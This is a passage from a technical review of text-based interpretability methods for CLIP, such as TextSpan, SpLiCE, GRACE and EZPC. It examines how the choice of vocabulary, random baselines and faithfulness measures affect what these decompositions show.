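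With few texts per head, the class-specific sentences did better than the general ones. This may be because the class-specific pool is about eight times as large, or because ChatGPT wrote it for the same thousand classes on which the researchers measured accuracy. The prompt told ChatGPT not to mention the name of the class, but a sentence that is true of almost all images of a class is still a strong hint. Gandelsman and colleagues don't report results for a random sample of 3,498 class-specific sentences, which would remove the difference in size, or for a dataset with other classes, which would remove the hints.

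Bhalla and colleagues also added the class names to their vocabulary. Many ImageNet classes are animal species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words cannot describe. Accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably once the names were available, so part of the earlier loss was due to missing vocabulary. But the class names are also the correct answers in the ImageNet test, and explaining the embedding of a merganser photograph by "red-breasted merganser" does not show how the model recognises the bird.

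### What the random vectors control for

The pool of random vectors controls for the small dimension of each head's output and for the benefit of picking the best of 3,498 candidates, so the gap between random vectors and sentences must come from some property of text embeddings.

That property could be one that text embeddings share, rather than the meaning of individual sentences. CLIP's training matches texts with images, so text embeddings probably vary most along directions in which images also vary, whereas Gaussian vectors spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. If a head's output varies in only ten of its 64 dimensions, a random direction in the head's space has on average 10/64, or 16%, of its squared length in those ten. If the average sentence had 40% there, whatever its subject, even irrelevant sentences would outperform the random vectors.

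A stricter baseline would draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the sentence embeddings. This would keep the overall shape of the pool but remove the meanings of individual texts. Another option is to swap texts between heads. If the ten texts chosen for the "Letters" head approximated the "Colors" head almost as well as the ten chosen for "Colors", neither list would describe its head in particular.

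Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt whole image embeddings from their 15,000 words and phrases, and separately from 15,000 random vectors. The words and phrases gave much higher zero-shot accuracy, but the random vectors often did about as well in cosine similarity. A high cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence for a vocabulary unless a random pool of the same size does worse.

### Four pools, from 3,498 to 1.35 million entries

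Gentile and colleagues compared pools by how well they rebuild singular vectors, which are the main directions that a head's value-output matrix reads from and writes to. They used four pools:

- the 3,498 TextSpan sentences;
- the SpLiCE vocabulary of Bhalla and colleagues, with 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases;
- WordNet, a lexical database of English with about 153,000 entries;
- ConceptNet 5.5, a multilingual collection of general knowledge with about 1.35 million entries.

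For the last four layers of ViT-L/14, each vector was rebuilt from 5, 10, 20 or 50 entries, chosen by each of three selection methods. The rebuilt vectors were compared with the originals by cosine similarity. ConceptNet gave the highest similarity in all twelve combinations.

Gentile and colleagues attribute this to what the candidate texts cover. The TextSpan sentences tend to describe whole scenes, while a singular vector often encodes one narrow attribute. The SpLiCE vocabulary has narrower entries, but Bhalla and colleagues pruned it so that no two concepts have a cosine similarity above 0.9. Gentile and colleagues say such pruning loses distinctions like the one between "cherry red" and "scarlet red".

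Both points are plausible, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of coverage from the effect of size, because it includes no random pool of 1.35 million vectors. Centring adds a smaller difference between the pools, because each has its own average embedding to subtract.

### How a larger pool fits better through search alone

Adding candidates to a pool never makes its best single match worse and usually makes it better, even if the new candidates are meaningless. The table estimates the size of this effect for random directions. It gives the typical cosine between a fixed direction in a head's 64-dimensional output space and the closest of $N$ random directions, with either sign allowed. The last column gives the number of bits needed to specify which five entries an explanation uses, $\log_2\binom{N}{5}$.

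| Entries in the pool | Best cosine by chance | Squared cosine | Bits to specify five entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,498 | 0.44 | 19% | 52 |
| 15,000 | 0.47 | 22% | 62 |
| 153,000 | 0.53 | 28% | 79 |
| 1,350,000 | 0.57 | 32% | 95 |

One meaningless pick from a pool of ConceptNet's size would therefore explain 32% of the squared length, compared with 19% for a pool of TextSpan's size. The effect is smaller in absolute terms if the method compares vectors in all 768 dimensions, as Gentile and colleagues do. If only positive weights are allowed, the best cosine by chance is then about 0.12 for the smaller pool and 0.17 for the larger one. Real text embeddings cluster instead of spreading evenly, so neither calculation measures how much of ConceptNet's lead comes from searching a larger pool, but both show that some of the lead would appear even if the additional entries had no relevance to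 CLIP.

Judging by the last column, it would be fairer to compare five ConceptNet entries, which take 95 bits to choose, with ten TextSpan sentences, which take 96. The two explanations would then have about the same freedom in their choice of texts, though the one with ten sentences would still have five more weights to adjust. The usual comparison, at an equal number of entries, favours the larger pool.

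Some of the ConceptNet labels look like products of this search. Gentile and colleagues summarise one direction of a colour head as "light green". Its entries include "white and green", "mint green" and "mint cream", but "bi asexual" has the second-largest weight. In an orange direction of the same head, the second-largest weight is on "cyanodiethylgold", perhaps because the text encoder responds to the fragments "cyan" and "gold" in a chemical name that was rare in its training data. A direction they summarise as "backyard" has "balcony bra" as its top entry.

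Other unusual entries make sense. "Nashville warbler" appears for a direction between yellow and blue, and the bird has a yellow breast and a blue-grey head. But readers can find a reason for many entries after the fact, and the larger the pool, the more often the algorithm will return an entry that can be explained this way. Most entries on these lists do fit their neighbours, but the odd ones suggest that closeness in CLIP's space doesn't guarantee relevance, especially for rare strings.

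### TextSpan with ConceptNet

Gentile and colleagues checked the labels against images, a test that does not depend on how well the vectors fit. For each singular vector, they retrieved the most similar images from CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. They then asked GPT-5-mini, a language model that can process images, to rate how well the images matched the vector's labels. They evaluated TextSpan in the same setting, once with its original sentences and once with ConceptNet.

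They concluded that TextSpan's explanations were coarser than those for single vectors and failed to capture the full function of a head. Both pools had this weakness, even though one was 386 times as large as the other. This is probably because TextSpan describes a whole head with a single list. A head can write in about 64 directions, and the labels for all of them together will match any one set of images less closely than labels for a single direction would. The test therefore compares descriptions that differ in what they describe as well as in quality. Comparing the two versions of TextSpan is more useful for judging the effect of the pool, because they differ only in their candidate texts.

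### Similar scores with different vocabularies

In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) tested two vocabularies with GRACE, a trained method that rebuilds whole image embeddings from concepts. One has 18,490 concepts from machine-written captions of ImageNet photographs, and the other has 15,000 from the captions in LAION, a large collection of web images. The results below are percentages for CLIP's ViT-B/32.

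| Task | ImageNet vocabulary | LAION vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 48.04 | 47.36 |
| Food101, accuracy | 62.67 | 61.60 |
| Flickr30k, correct caption ranked first | 48.48 | 48.24 |
| COCO, correct caption ranked first | 41.80 | 41.32 |
| Flowers102, accuracy | 32.14 | 25.11 |

Peirone and colleagues call their method robust to the choice of vocabulary, and four of these five rows support this claim. On the flower dataset Flowers102, the LAION vocabulary loses more than a fifth of the accuracy. When they also used captions during training, the two vocabularies reached almost the same accuracy on this dataset (28.82% and 28.57%). The rebuilt embeddings still preserved the original model's predictions better with the ImageNet vocabulary (41.18% compared with 36.79%), so vocabularies with similar accuracy can differ in faithfulness.

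GRACE also learns a new mapping for each vocabulary, including a rotation of the concept embeddings. This training can compensate for some of the differences between vocabularies, which TextSpan cannot do. The stable scores therefore reflect the vocabulary and the learned mapping together.

The video experiments in the same paper test the rebuilt embedding and the explanation separately. They use a different vision–language model, Perception Encoder, with several vocabularies. In one task, the model has to pick which of five clips from the same video matches a text. In the other, Peirone and colleagues calculate the similarity of two videos directly from the videos' concept weights and correlate it with human judgments.

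| Vocabulary | Concepts | Correct clip found | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frequent verbs and nouns from captions | 2,139 | 36.06% | 0.563 |
| Verbs and nouns grouped by meaning | 700 | 35.43% | 0.510 |
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 34.76% | 0.523 |

Clip retrieval, which depends on the rebuilt embeddings, hardly changes. The correlation changes more; it depends on the concept weights, which are the explanation itself. Pruning the largest vocabulary to 79 concepts lowered the correlation to 0.421. The grouped vocabulary merges "brush", "mop", "scrub" and similar verbs into "clean". This barely affects clip retrieval, but it removes distinctions people use to judge whether two videos are alike.

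None of these results shows whether two vocabularies give the same explanation for the same part of a model. The most direct evidence comes from Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. They studied how each neuron, an individual unit of an MLP block, affects the image embedding through later attention heads. This effect lies mostly along one direction, which they approximated by a weighted sum of texts, using first sentences about ImageNet classes and then 30,000 common English words. The sentences gave higher accuracy with few texts per neuron, but the gap vanished with more texts.

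The labels below are the top-ranked ones from sums of 128 texts per neuron in layer 9 of ViT-B/32. A minus sign marks a negative weight.

| Neuron | Class descriptions (abridged) | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | falling snowflakes; extreme weather; − bucket on a construction site; holiday service | snowy; frost; closings; advent |
| 391 | wooden sled; wooden cutting board; beach accessories; − syringe and surgical mask | woodworking; − swelling; cedar; heirloom |
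| 2137 | lime garnish; candies in glass; − lifeboat equipment; melting popsicle | refreshments; gelatin; sour; cosmopolitan |
| 2914 | stretch limousine; pinstriped suit; celebrity caricature; a bullmastiff's neck folds | motorhome; yacht; cirrus; cabriolet |

Both pools suggest snow for neuron 4 and wood for neuron 391. For neuron 2914, the first list might suggest wealth and the second might suggest vehicles. (The bullmastiff is an ImageNet class, so this pool contains at least one of the test's answers.) The two pools would lead to different descriptions of this neuron, even though they support nearly the same classification accuracy when enough texts are used.

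Scores can stay stable while labels change because the scores depend on the vector that the texts add up to. Two sets of texts with none in common can approximate the same vector and so give the same accuracy. A stable score is good evidence that the vector can be built from text, but evidence for a particular label has to come from finding it again with a pool that someone else built differently.

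Some head labels stay similar when the pool changes. For head 3 of layer 22, TextSpan chose "An image of legs", "A jacket", "A helmet", "A scarf" and "A table". Gentile and colleagues used ConceptNet and no images, and found "pair of short pantlegs", "shirt arm", "nest table" and "table" among the entries for the head's two main output directions. Both sets of labels include the unusual combination of clothing and tables, so it is unlikely to result only from the ChatGPT sentences that TextSpan chose from. However, both pools went through the same text encoder and would share any distortion it introduces.

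### Concepts missing from the pool

All these algorithms choose the best entry in a list, so a concept missing from the list cannot appear in the explanation, however strongly the model encodes it. The algorithm instead labels the direction with the closest text in the list, and the output doesn't show that this label is a substitute.

For example, a pool filtered to remove sexual and violent terms cannot provide those terms as labels. Bhalla and colleagues removed captions flagged as unsafe before collecting their vocabulary, and Gentile and colleagues describe the TextSpan pool as filtered too. Gentile and colleagues used ConceptNet, which retains such terms, and found singular vectors whose labels concern nudity, violence and similar subjects.

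They then removed these vectors or reversed their effect, and measured how often the model ranked the corresponding safe caption in its top ten results for an unsafe image. The share rose only from 38.9% to 40.4%. The vectors with unsafe labels therefore account for little of the model's behaviour on such images. An unfiltered pool allows unsafe content to be named, but the vectors with those labels do not contain everything the model encodes about it.

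Filtering the pool can also make the description of an image milder than its embedding warrants. Bhalla and colleagues found "bra" and "swimwear" among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman" in CIFAR100. They looked through the images and found that at least 70 of 600 showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partially undressed. If the embeddings encode nudity and the vocabulary has no explicit word for it, words for scanty clothing are the closest substitutes. The decomposition cannot show whether the embeddings encode the clothing or the bare skin.

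A concept missing from the pool may also explain why some heads have no clear role. The texts for head 5 of layer 20 include "an image of samoa", "Urban nostalgia", "A photo with the letter K", "Image snapped in the Colorado Rockies" and "Serendipitous discovery". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent property, work only in combination with others, or encode a property that no text in the pool describes. The replacement test with 60 texts cannot detect a missing description, because 60 directions fit well even if every label is a substitute.

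## Accuracy kept and geometry lost in sparse word decompositions

TextSpan can use 60 texts to cover a head's roughly 64 directions, so it leaves out little of the head's output. SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, usually uses only 15 to 30 words to approximate a whole image embedding, which has 512 dimensions in their main model, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32. The approximation misses much of the vector. Zero-shot accuracy often stays close to the original model's, but cosine similarity to the original embedding is often no better than with a dictionary of random vectors.

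### How SpLiCE chooses its words

Let $z$ be an image embedding after centring and rescaling to length 1, and let the columns of $C$ be the word embeddings after the same treatment. SpLiCE looks for a list of weights $w$, one per word and none of them negative. Ideally it would use the fewest words that reach a chosen cosine similarity:

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \|w\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \left\langle z, \frac{Cw}{\|Cw\|}\right\rangle \ge 1-\epsilon .$$

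Here $\|w\|_0$ is the number of weights that are not zero. As with TextSpan, an exact search is impractical, so Bhalla and colleagues solve an easier problem instead:

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \|Cw - z\|_2^2 + 2\lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises distance from $z$ and the second penalises the sum of the weights. A larger $\lambda$ sets more weights to exactly zero. It also shrinks the remaining weights, which makes $Cw$ too short, so SpLiCE rescales the result to length 1. It then adds the average image embedding back and rescales again.

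Bhalla and colleagues also give conditions under which an exact decomposition of this kind must exist. They assume that an image or caption arises from a list of concepts, each present to some degree, together with non-semantic factors such as camera angle, lighting or sentence structure. The four conditions are:

1. Each image contains only a few of all possible concepts.
2. CLIP's encoders ignore the non-semantic factors and are linear in the concepts, so the embedding of a scene is the weighted sum of the embeddings of its concepts.
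3. An image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.
4. A single word names each concept.

The proof uses linearity to write the image embedding as a sum of concept embeddings, and the first condition ensures that the sum has few terms. The third condition allows text embeddings to replace the image embeddings of the concepts, and the fourth ensures that each text embedding represents a single word.

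Real models meet these conditions only roughly. The modality gap violates the third, and centring removes only part of the gap. The fourth fails for concepts such as "butter chicken", an example from the paper. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so when they fail, a decomposition may still work but is no longer guaranteed to.

### What a few dozen words preserve

Bhalla and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy with 20 to 35 words per image on four datasets, and with 512 words on three others.

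| Dataset | Words per image | Original embeddings | Rebuilt embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 20–35 | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397 | 20–35 | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101 | 20–35 | 90% | 86% |
| VOC2007 | 20–35 | 92% | 83% |
| CIFAR100 | 512 | 75.0% | 76.8% |
| MIT States | 512 | 46.9% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet | 512 | 55.2% | 55.2% |

With 20 to 35 words, accuracy fell by nine points on VOC2007, so the paper's description of the loss as minor fits the other three datasets better. Fewer than five words gave accuracy similar to the original on CIFAR100 and MIT States, but ImageNet needed more.

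The results with 512 words are less surprising, since 512 independent words with weights of either sign could reproduce any vector in 512 dimensions. But SpLiCE allows only positive weights, so an exact fit is not guaranteed. On CIFAR100 the rebuilt embeddings did better than the originals, so at least 1.8% of the predictions changed.

The rescaling is one possible cause. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) point out in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* that centring and rescaling discard the length of the centred vector, so even a perfect fit would not restore the original embedding. Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between images, so the centred part of a typical embedding has a length of about 0.84. SpLiCE sets it to 1, which gives the image-specific part about a fifth more weight relative to the mean. The constant that the mean adds to each class score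 then matters less, which can change predictions even if the words stay the same.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the word dictionary with dictionaries of the same size made of random or learned vectors. They learned one dictionary from the images of COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and another from its captions. Fitting adjusts a dictionary's vectors until a few of them rebuild each embedding as closely as possible. The dictionary fitted to images gave the highest cosine similarity, well above that of the words. However, the words gave much higher zero-shot accuracy than either the random or the learned vectors.

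The two rankings differ because the dictionaries capture different directions. The dictionary fitted to photographs minimises squared error, so its vectors follow the directions in which photographs vary most, whether or not any class name refers to them. The word embeddings come from the same text encoder as the class names, so a few words can capture the directions that separate "camel" from "kangaroo" while missing most of the remaining variation.

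Retrieval requires more information from the embedding than classification does, because captions mention details that class names leave out. When SpLiCE used around 50 words per image on sets of 1,024 COCO images, the correct image appeared among the top five results for a caption about 15% less often. Of the four dictionaries, the word dictionary was best when the decompositions were very short, but above 30 entries per image, the dictionary fitted to images was slightly better at finding images from captions.

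Later comparisons found much larger losses. Peirone and colleagues ran SpLiCE on CLIP's ViT-B/32, and Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, ran it on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The score in the second test is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on two groups of classes, so it is low if either accuracy is low.

| Test | Image encoder | Original | SpLiCE |
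|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | ViT-B/32 | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| COCO, correct caption ranked first | ViT-B/32 | 51.9% | 32.3% |
| Flickr30k, correct caption ranked first | ViT-B/32 | 67.2% | 36.4% |
| Places365, harmonic mean | ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet-100, harmonic mean | ResNet-50 | 69.3% | 38.9% |
| CUB (200 bird species), harmonic mean | ResNet-50 | 47.4% | 7.0% |

Some of this loss may come from the settings. Ozdemir and colleagues used the official code's defaults, and a penalty that suits one model may leave too few words in another. But the method itself could also explain the pattern across datasets. A general vocabulary has few words that distinguish one sparrow from another, and accuracy on the bird species fell to almost nothing. SpLiCE's accuracy is close to CLIP's when the classes are broad and the penalty suits the model, but there is little reason to expect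 this for finer distinctions.

### An example with three dimensions

Suppose an image has the unit-length embedding $z = (0.4, 0.3, 0.866)$, and the two class texts have embeddings $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The class scores are 0.4 and 0.3, so the model predicts the first class.

Dropping the third coordinate gives the approximation $(0.4, 0.3, 0)$. The scores are still 0.4 and 0.3, so the prediction is the same. But the cosine similarity between the approximation and $z$ is 0.5, and 75% of $z$'s squared length is gone.

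The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is determined by the component of $z$ along $(1,-1,0)$. This component accounts for 0.5% of the squared length of $z$, so an approximation can lose nearly everything else and still classify the image correctly. Conversely, the vector $(0.3, 0.4, 0.866)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with $z$ but belongs to the other class.

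If a third class with the text embedding $(0,0,1)$ were added, the original embedding would score 0.866 for it and be assigned to it. The first approximation would score 0 and remain in the first class, because it lost the original's third component.

More generally, if $\hat z$ is the approximation, the prediction changes from class $a$ to class $b$ only when

$$\langle \hat z - z,\; t_b - t_a\rangle > \langle z,\; t_a - t_b\rangle$$

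for some class $b$, where $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the class texts. The right-hand side is the margin by which class $a$ was ahead. Even along directions in which class texts differ, accuracy therefore detects an error only when it exceeds this margin. ImageNet's thousand classes may differ at least a little in every direction of a 512-dimensional space. But an error along a direction in which they hardly differ has to be very large before it changes a prediction.

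A stricter test compares all class scores instead of only the winning class. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) requires faithfulness measures to count errors across all of a model's outputs. This test would detect changes too small to alter the winning class, but it would still miss the loss in the two-class example, where both scores are exactly right although most of the vector is missing.

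### Whether the missing part is non-semantic

Bhalla and colleagues interpret high accuracy combined with low cosine similarity as a sign that the words capture the embedding's semantic content and that the missing part is non-semantic. On this reading, the missing part would hold things like lighting and camera angle, and an explanation could leave it out without loss.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's second condition. If CLIP's encoders ignored non-semantic factors, as that condition requires, the embedding would have no non-semantic part, and a suitable vocabulary would reconstruct it almost exactly. A large non-semantic residual would mean that the condition fails, so the proof that a decomposition exists would no longer hold.

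"Non-semantic" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the residual has nothing to do with what the image shows, that the vocabulary has no words for it, or that the chosen tasks do not use it. High accuracy supports only the third reading. Results on other tasks are evidence against the first, which is the strongest. With 512 words, SpLiCE recovered the ImageNet accuracy that shorter decompositions had lost, so the residual of the shorter ones contained information about object categories. The losses on bird species and in caption retrieval are further evidence, since species and captions are semantic by any ordinary definition.

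Linear classifiers give only limited support to Bhalla and colleagues' reading. A classifier trained on original CIFAR100 embeddings reached 97% on those embeddings, 96% on embeddings rebuilt from three words, and 97% on embeddings rebuilt from 117 words. On MIT States, the corresponding classifier reached 88.3% both with the originals and with four words. Because CIFAR100 accuracy hardly changed with about 40 times as many words, this test can't show what the additional words contribute, and it is equally uninformative about the residual.

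Bhalla and colleagues also decomposed the average image embedding and found words such as "flickr", "posed" and "closeup". They concluded that centring removes information about the medium but little about the content. This is plausible, but it concerns the mean, which SpLiCE adds back at the end, and not the residual, which differs for each image.

A direct test would train a classifier on the residuals alone. If the residual is non-semantic, the classifier should fail to predict the number of objects, their arrangement or the species of a bird, but succeed at predicting lighting or camera angle. The same classifier would have to predict all of these from the full embeddings, since otherwise failure might only show that CLIP does not encode the property. Another test would photograph one scene under different lighting. The word weights should stay the same and the residual should change.

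Several tasks might need the information that the word decomposition leaves out. A weighted word list has no order, so "a cup on a book" and "a book on a cup" receive the same list, and any information CLIP has about the arrangement must end up in the residual or distort the weights. Telling two photographs of similar kitchens apart may depend on details that no common word describes. Generating an image from an embedding may also depend on such details, since lighting and camera angle are part of the desired result.

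### GRACE and agreement with the original model

GRACE, the method of Peirone and colleagues, gives up on matching each embedding closely and tries to preserve the relations between embeddings. It first computes the cosine similarity between an image and every word in the vocabulary. A small neural network then computes a factor between 0 and 1 for each word, depending on the image, and GRACE multiplies the word's similarity by it. A softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The rebuilt embedding is

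$$\tilde z = w^\top C Q ,$$

where the rows of $C$ are now the word embeddings and $Q$ is a learned rotation that moves all of them together. (Strictly, $Q$ may also include a reflection.)

The two main goals of training are to place each rebuilt embedding closer to its own original than to the originals of other images, and to make the cosine similarity between any two rebuilt embeddings match that between their originals. Further loss terms favour short word lists and similar weights for images of the same category.

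Peirone and colleagues report accuracy and faithfulness separately, defining faithfulness as how well the rebuilt embeddings preserve the original model's predictions. Faithfulness is close to the agreement measure that the replacement test for TextSpan lacked. They also tested EXPLAIN-R, which takes its concepts from captions that a separate model generates for each image. The table shows percentages for CLIP's ViT-B/32. In the COCO task, the model must find the image that matches a caption.

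| Method | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, faithfulness | COCO, correct image first | COCO, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.92 | – | 47.48 | – |
| SpLiCE | 42.91 | 51.33 | 29.92 | 38.26 |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.77 | 50.19 | 47.42 | 39.68 |
| GRACE | 48.04 | 60.15 | 33.56 | 47.36 |

EXPLAIN-R scores 47.42% on COCO, almost the same as the original model's 47.48%, but it preserves only about 40% of the original's choices. It succeeds and fails on different captions than the original does, probably because the captioning model adds its own information. On ImageNet, GRACE loses about 14 points of accuracy and changes about 40% of the predictions. An explanation of the rebuilt embeddings may therefore not apply to the original model's predictions.

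GRACE preserves more of CLIP's original predictions than SpLiCE, but it lowers CLIP's accuracy on Flowers102 from 63.39% to 32.14%. Its gain in faithfulness depends on moving the word embeddings from their original positions in CLIP's space. Peirone and colleagues tested how freely the embeddings should be allowed to move, using clip retrieval and video similarity, the tasks on which they also compared vocabularies.

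| Permitted change to the word embeddings | Correct clip found within one video | Faithfulness | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.59% | 67.08% | 0.539 |
| Rotation | 35.43% | 77.86% | 0.510 |
| Any linear map | 36.08% | 79.94% | 0.483 |
| Small neural network | 36.15% | 80.37% | 0.479 |

The more freedom a decomposition has, the better its rebuilt embeddings imitate the original model, but the less well its weights match human judgment. After a rotation, the vector that GRACE adds for "dog" is no longer CLIP's embedding of "dog". The rotation preserves the angles between word vectors, so "dog" stays close to "puppy", but the link between each word and its direction is weaker than in SpLiCE.

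With a larger vocabulary, GRACE's weights had a correlation of 0.563 with human judgments, compared with 0.517 for the original embeddings. Peirone and colleagues conclude that the concepts filter out irrelevant noise, which would suggest that what the words leave out is not semantic. However, they scored the original embeddings by comparing each video with the other video's caption, and the weights by comparing the two videos directly. When they used the caption comparison for GRACE's rebuilt embeddings, the correlation was only 0.415, so removing the "noise" lowered the correlation when both were measured the same way.

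### Deleting concepts from an embedding

If a word's weight represents a concept, removing the word should remove the model's ability to recognise that concept and leave its other abilities intact. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They set the weights of words for glasses to zero, rebuilt the embeddings and used a zero-shot classifier to predict whether each person wore glasses. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

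The deletion was selective but incomplete. Half of the classifier's advantage over chance (50%) survived, so other words in the decomposition must have carried information about glasses. The experiment also used rebuilt embeddings, which exclude the residual. Subtracting the same words from the original embedding would also leave any information about glasses that the residual contains.

A second experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset in which land birds usually appear in front of land. A linear classifier recognised 48% of the water birds shown on land. After the researchers removed its weights for "bamboo", "forest" and related words, it recognised 60%, while its accuracy for land birds on land fell only from 98% to 97%. The words were evidently connected to the background, but most of the gap between the two groups remained.

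Ozdemir and colleagues also used deletion to check the explanations that their method, EZPC, produces. The method learns a matrix $A$ with one column for each of several thousand concept phrases. For an image embedding $v$ and a class text $t_k$, both written as rows, the class score is a sum over concepts:

$$\langle vA,\; t_kA\rangle = \sum_{j} (vA)_j\,(t_kA)_j .$$

Each term is one concept's contribution to the score, and the explanation shown to a user lists the ten largest contributions. Training starts from the text embeddings of the phrases and balances keeping the columns close to these embeddings against reproducing CLIP's class probabilities.

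Ozdemir and colleagues subtracted the largest contributions for 5,000 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and counted how often the predicted class changed.

| Concepts removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Largest 1 | 5.9% |
| Largest 3 | 9.9% |
| Largest 5 | 13.2% |
| Largest 10 | 16.9% |
| Random 10 | 1.4% |

The EZPC paper takes the gap between the last two rows as evidence that CLIP causally uses the concepts. But the test ranks concepts by their contribution to a sum and then subtracts the largest ones, so the score has to fall by more than it would for ten random terms, even if the columns of $A$ had arbitrary names. The test shows that EZPC's explanation describes EZPC's own arithmetic. How well the explanation applies to CLIP depends on how often EZPC and CLIP agree, which is 92.9% of the time on ImageNet-100 and 72.4% on the full ImageNet.

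The table also gives a rough idea of how much the explanation leaves out. An average of 490 concepts were active per image, and when the ten that a user would see were removed, the rest were enough to keep 83% of the predictions the same.

Separate evidence is needed that the trained columns still match the phrases they are named after. Trained columns have an average cosine similarity of 0.65 with the embeddings of their own phrases, which Ozdemir and colleagues describe as preserving the phrases' meaning. However, this is lower than the average similarity between the original embeddings of two different phrases, which is 0.69. Centring the vectors first, or checking whether each column is closer to its own phrase than to the others, would make the 0.65 figure easier to interpret.

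Tests with images give some labels better support. For the concept "large wings", the images with the highest activation showed birds. Another comparison covered only two concepts and photographs of one species, the indigo bunting, which is a blue songbird. The strongest activation for "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird in 96.7% of cases, compared with 1.7% for "a red face".

Peirone and colleagues removed one concept from the weights of two similar videos. The videos' similarity dropped sharply under SpLiCE but hardly at all under GRACE, which they count in GRACE's favour because its explanation is robust to a mistaken concept. By the standard of Ozdemir and colleagues, however, a concept whose removal changes nothing has no demonstrated role. Both views can be right, because a decomposition may spread the same information over several related words. The effect of deleting one word then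 measures how much the others can replace it, so a fair test would have to remove the whole group.

### Ten words out of 450

Kamiya and colleagues applied SpLiCE to text embeddings, where the gap between images and texts doesn't matter. They studied prompt learning, which replaces the words around a class name, such as "a photo of a", with vectors trained to improve accuracy. People can't read these vectors, so the researchers decomposed each class's text embedding, both before and after training, into words from a fixed list of 10,000.

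With a weak penalty, the rebuilt embeddings reached a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the learned ones, but this took about 450 words per class. Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is not a concise explanation, and they did not measure how well the ten words they display would rebuild the embeddings on their own. The similarity also partly reflects the mean embedding, which the method adds back. If pairs of texts have an average similarity of about 0.5, as Liang and colleagues found for captions, the mean alone would reach a similarity of about 0.7.

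Across 11 datasets, an average of 1.6 of the ten highest-ranked words for a class stayed in the top ten after training, while 6.8 fell below rank 100. The change was greatest for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images on which prompt learning raised accuracy by 60.3 percentage points. For its class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, and "defend" and "baseman" entered it. Datasets whose words changed more tended to gain more accuracy (a correlation of 0.64), but this is weak evidence because there are only 11 datasets and EuroSAT is an extreme case.

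Kamiya and colleagues caution against concluding that the trained prompt has replaced farmland with baseball, because words with similar embeddings can substitute for each other in the decomposition. A small shift in the embedding might therefore reorder the word list without a comparable change in what the embedding represents. They did not delete words to test whether the predictions depended on them. They also give no baseline for how much the list would change between two ordinary prompts with the same meaning, such as "a photo of farmland" and "a picture of farmland", so the turnover may reflect what the prompt learned or the instability of the word list.

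## Different texts that span the same directions

A list of texts affects the approximation only through its span. If two lists span the same subspace, they give the same approximation of every vector, whatever the texts mean. Suppose the columns of $A$ are the embeddings on one list and the columns of $AB$ are those on another, where $B$ is an invertible matrix that writes each new text as a weighted sum of the old ones. Projecting a vector onto the second list means multiplying it by

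$$AB\,(B^\top A^\top A B)^{-1}B^\top A^\top = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top .$$

The matrix $B$ cancels, so both lists give identical approximations and only the weights on the texts differ. Zero-shot accuracy, cosine similarity, explained variance and any other test that uses only the approximated vectors therefore give the same result for both lists.

In the worked example for TextSpan, the head's outputs were $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the algorithm picked the texts $a=(1,0)$ and $c=(0,1)$ but not $b=(0.8,0.6)$. Any two of these three texts span the plane.

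| Texts | Variance explained | Output $(3,0)$ | Output $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $c$ | 100% | $3a$ | $c$ |
| $a$ and $b$ | 100% | $3a$ | $1.67b - 1.33a$ |
| $b$ and $c$ | 100% | $3.75b - 2.25c$ | $c$ |

Suppose $a$ is "a snowy field", $b$ is "a snowy forest" and $c$ is "a forest". Someone who saw $a$ and $b$ would probably call this a snow head, and someone who saw $b$ and $c$ would call it a forest head. Replacing one pair with the other would likely change what people call the head, but it changes none of the measures.

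One list of texts can replace another exactly only if both span the same subspace. With 60 texts in a space of about 64 dimensions, any two lists have nearly the same span. With five texts, other lists usually span a different subspace and can fit worse. The labels then depend on how the algorithm chooses between candidates with similar scores.

### TextSpan as a matching pursuit

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) showed that TextSpan is a variant of Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (SOMP), a signal-processing algorithm from 2006. SOMP approximates many vectors at once with a few entries from a fixed dictionary. In each round, it takes the dot product of each entry with what is left of each vector, adds up the absolute values for each entry and picks the entry with the largest sum. It then refits the weights of all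 chosen entries by least squares and subtracts the resulting approximations from the original vectors.

Unlike SOMP, TextSpan first projects the texts onto the head's space, and it ranks them by the variance of their dot products instead of the sum of absolute values. It also removes each chosen direction from the remaining texts, but this does not affect the scores. Basile and colleagues proved by induction that, given the same dictionary and ranking rule, both algorithms pick the same texts and leave the same residual.

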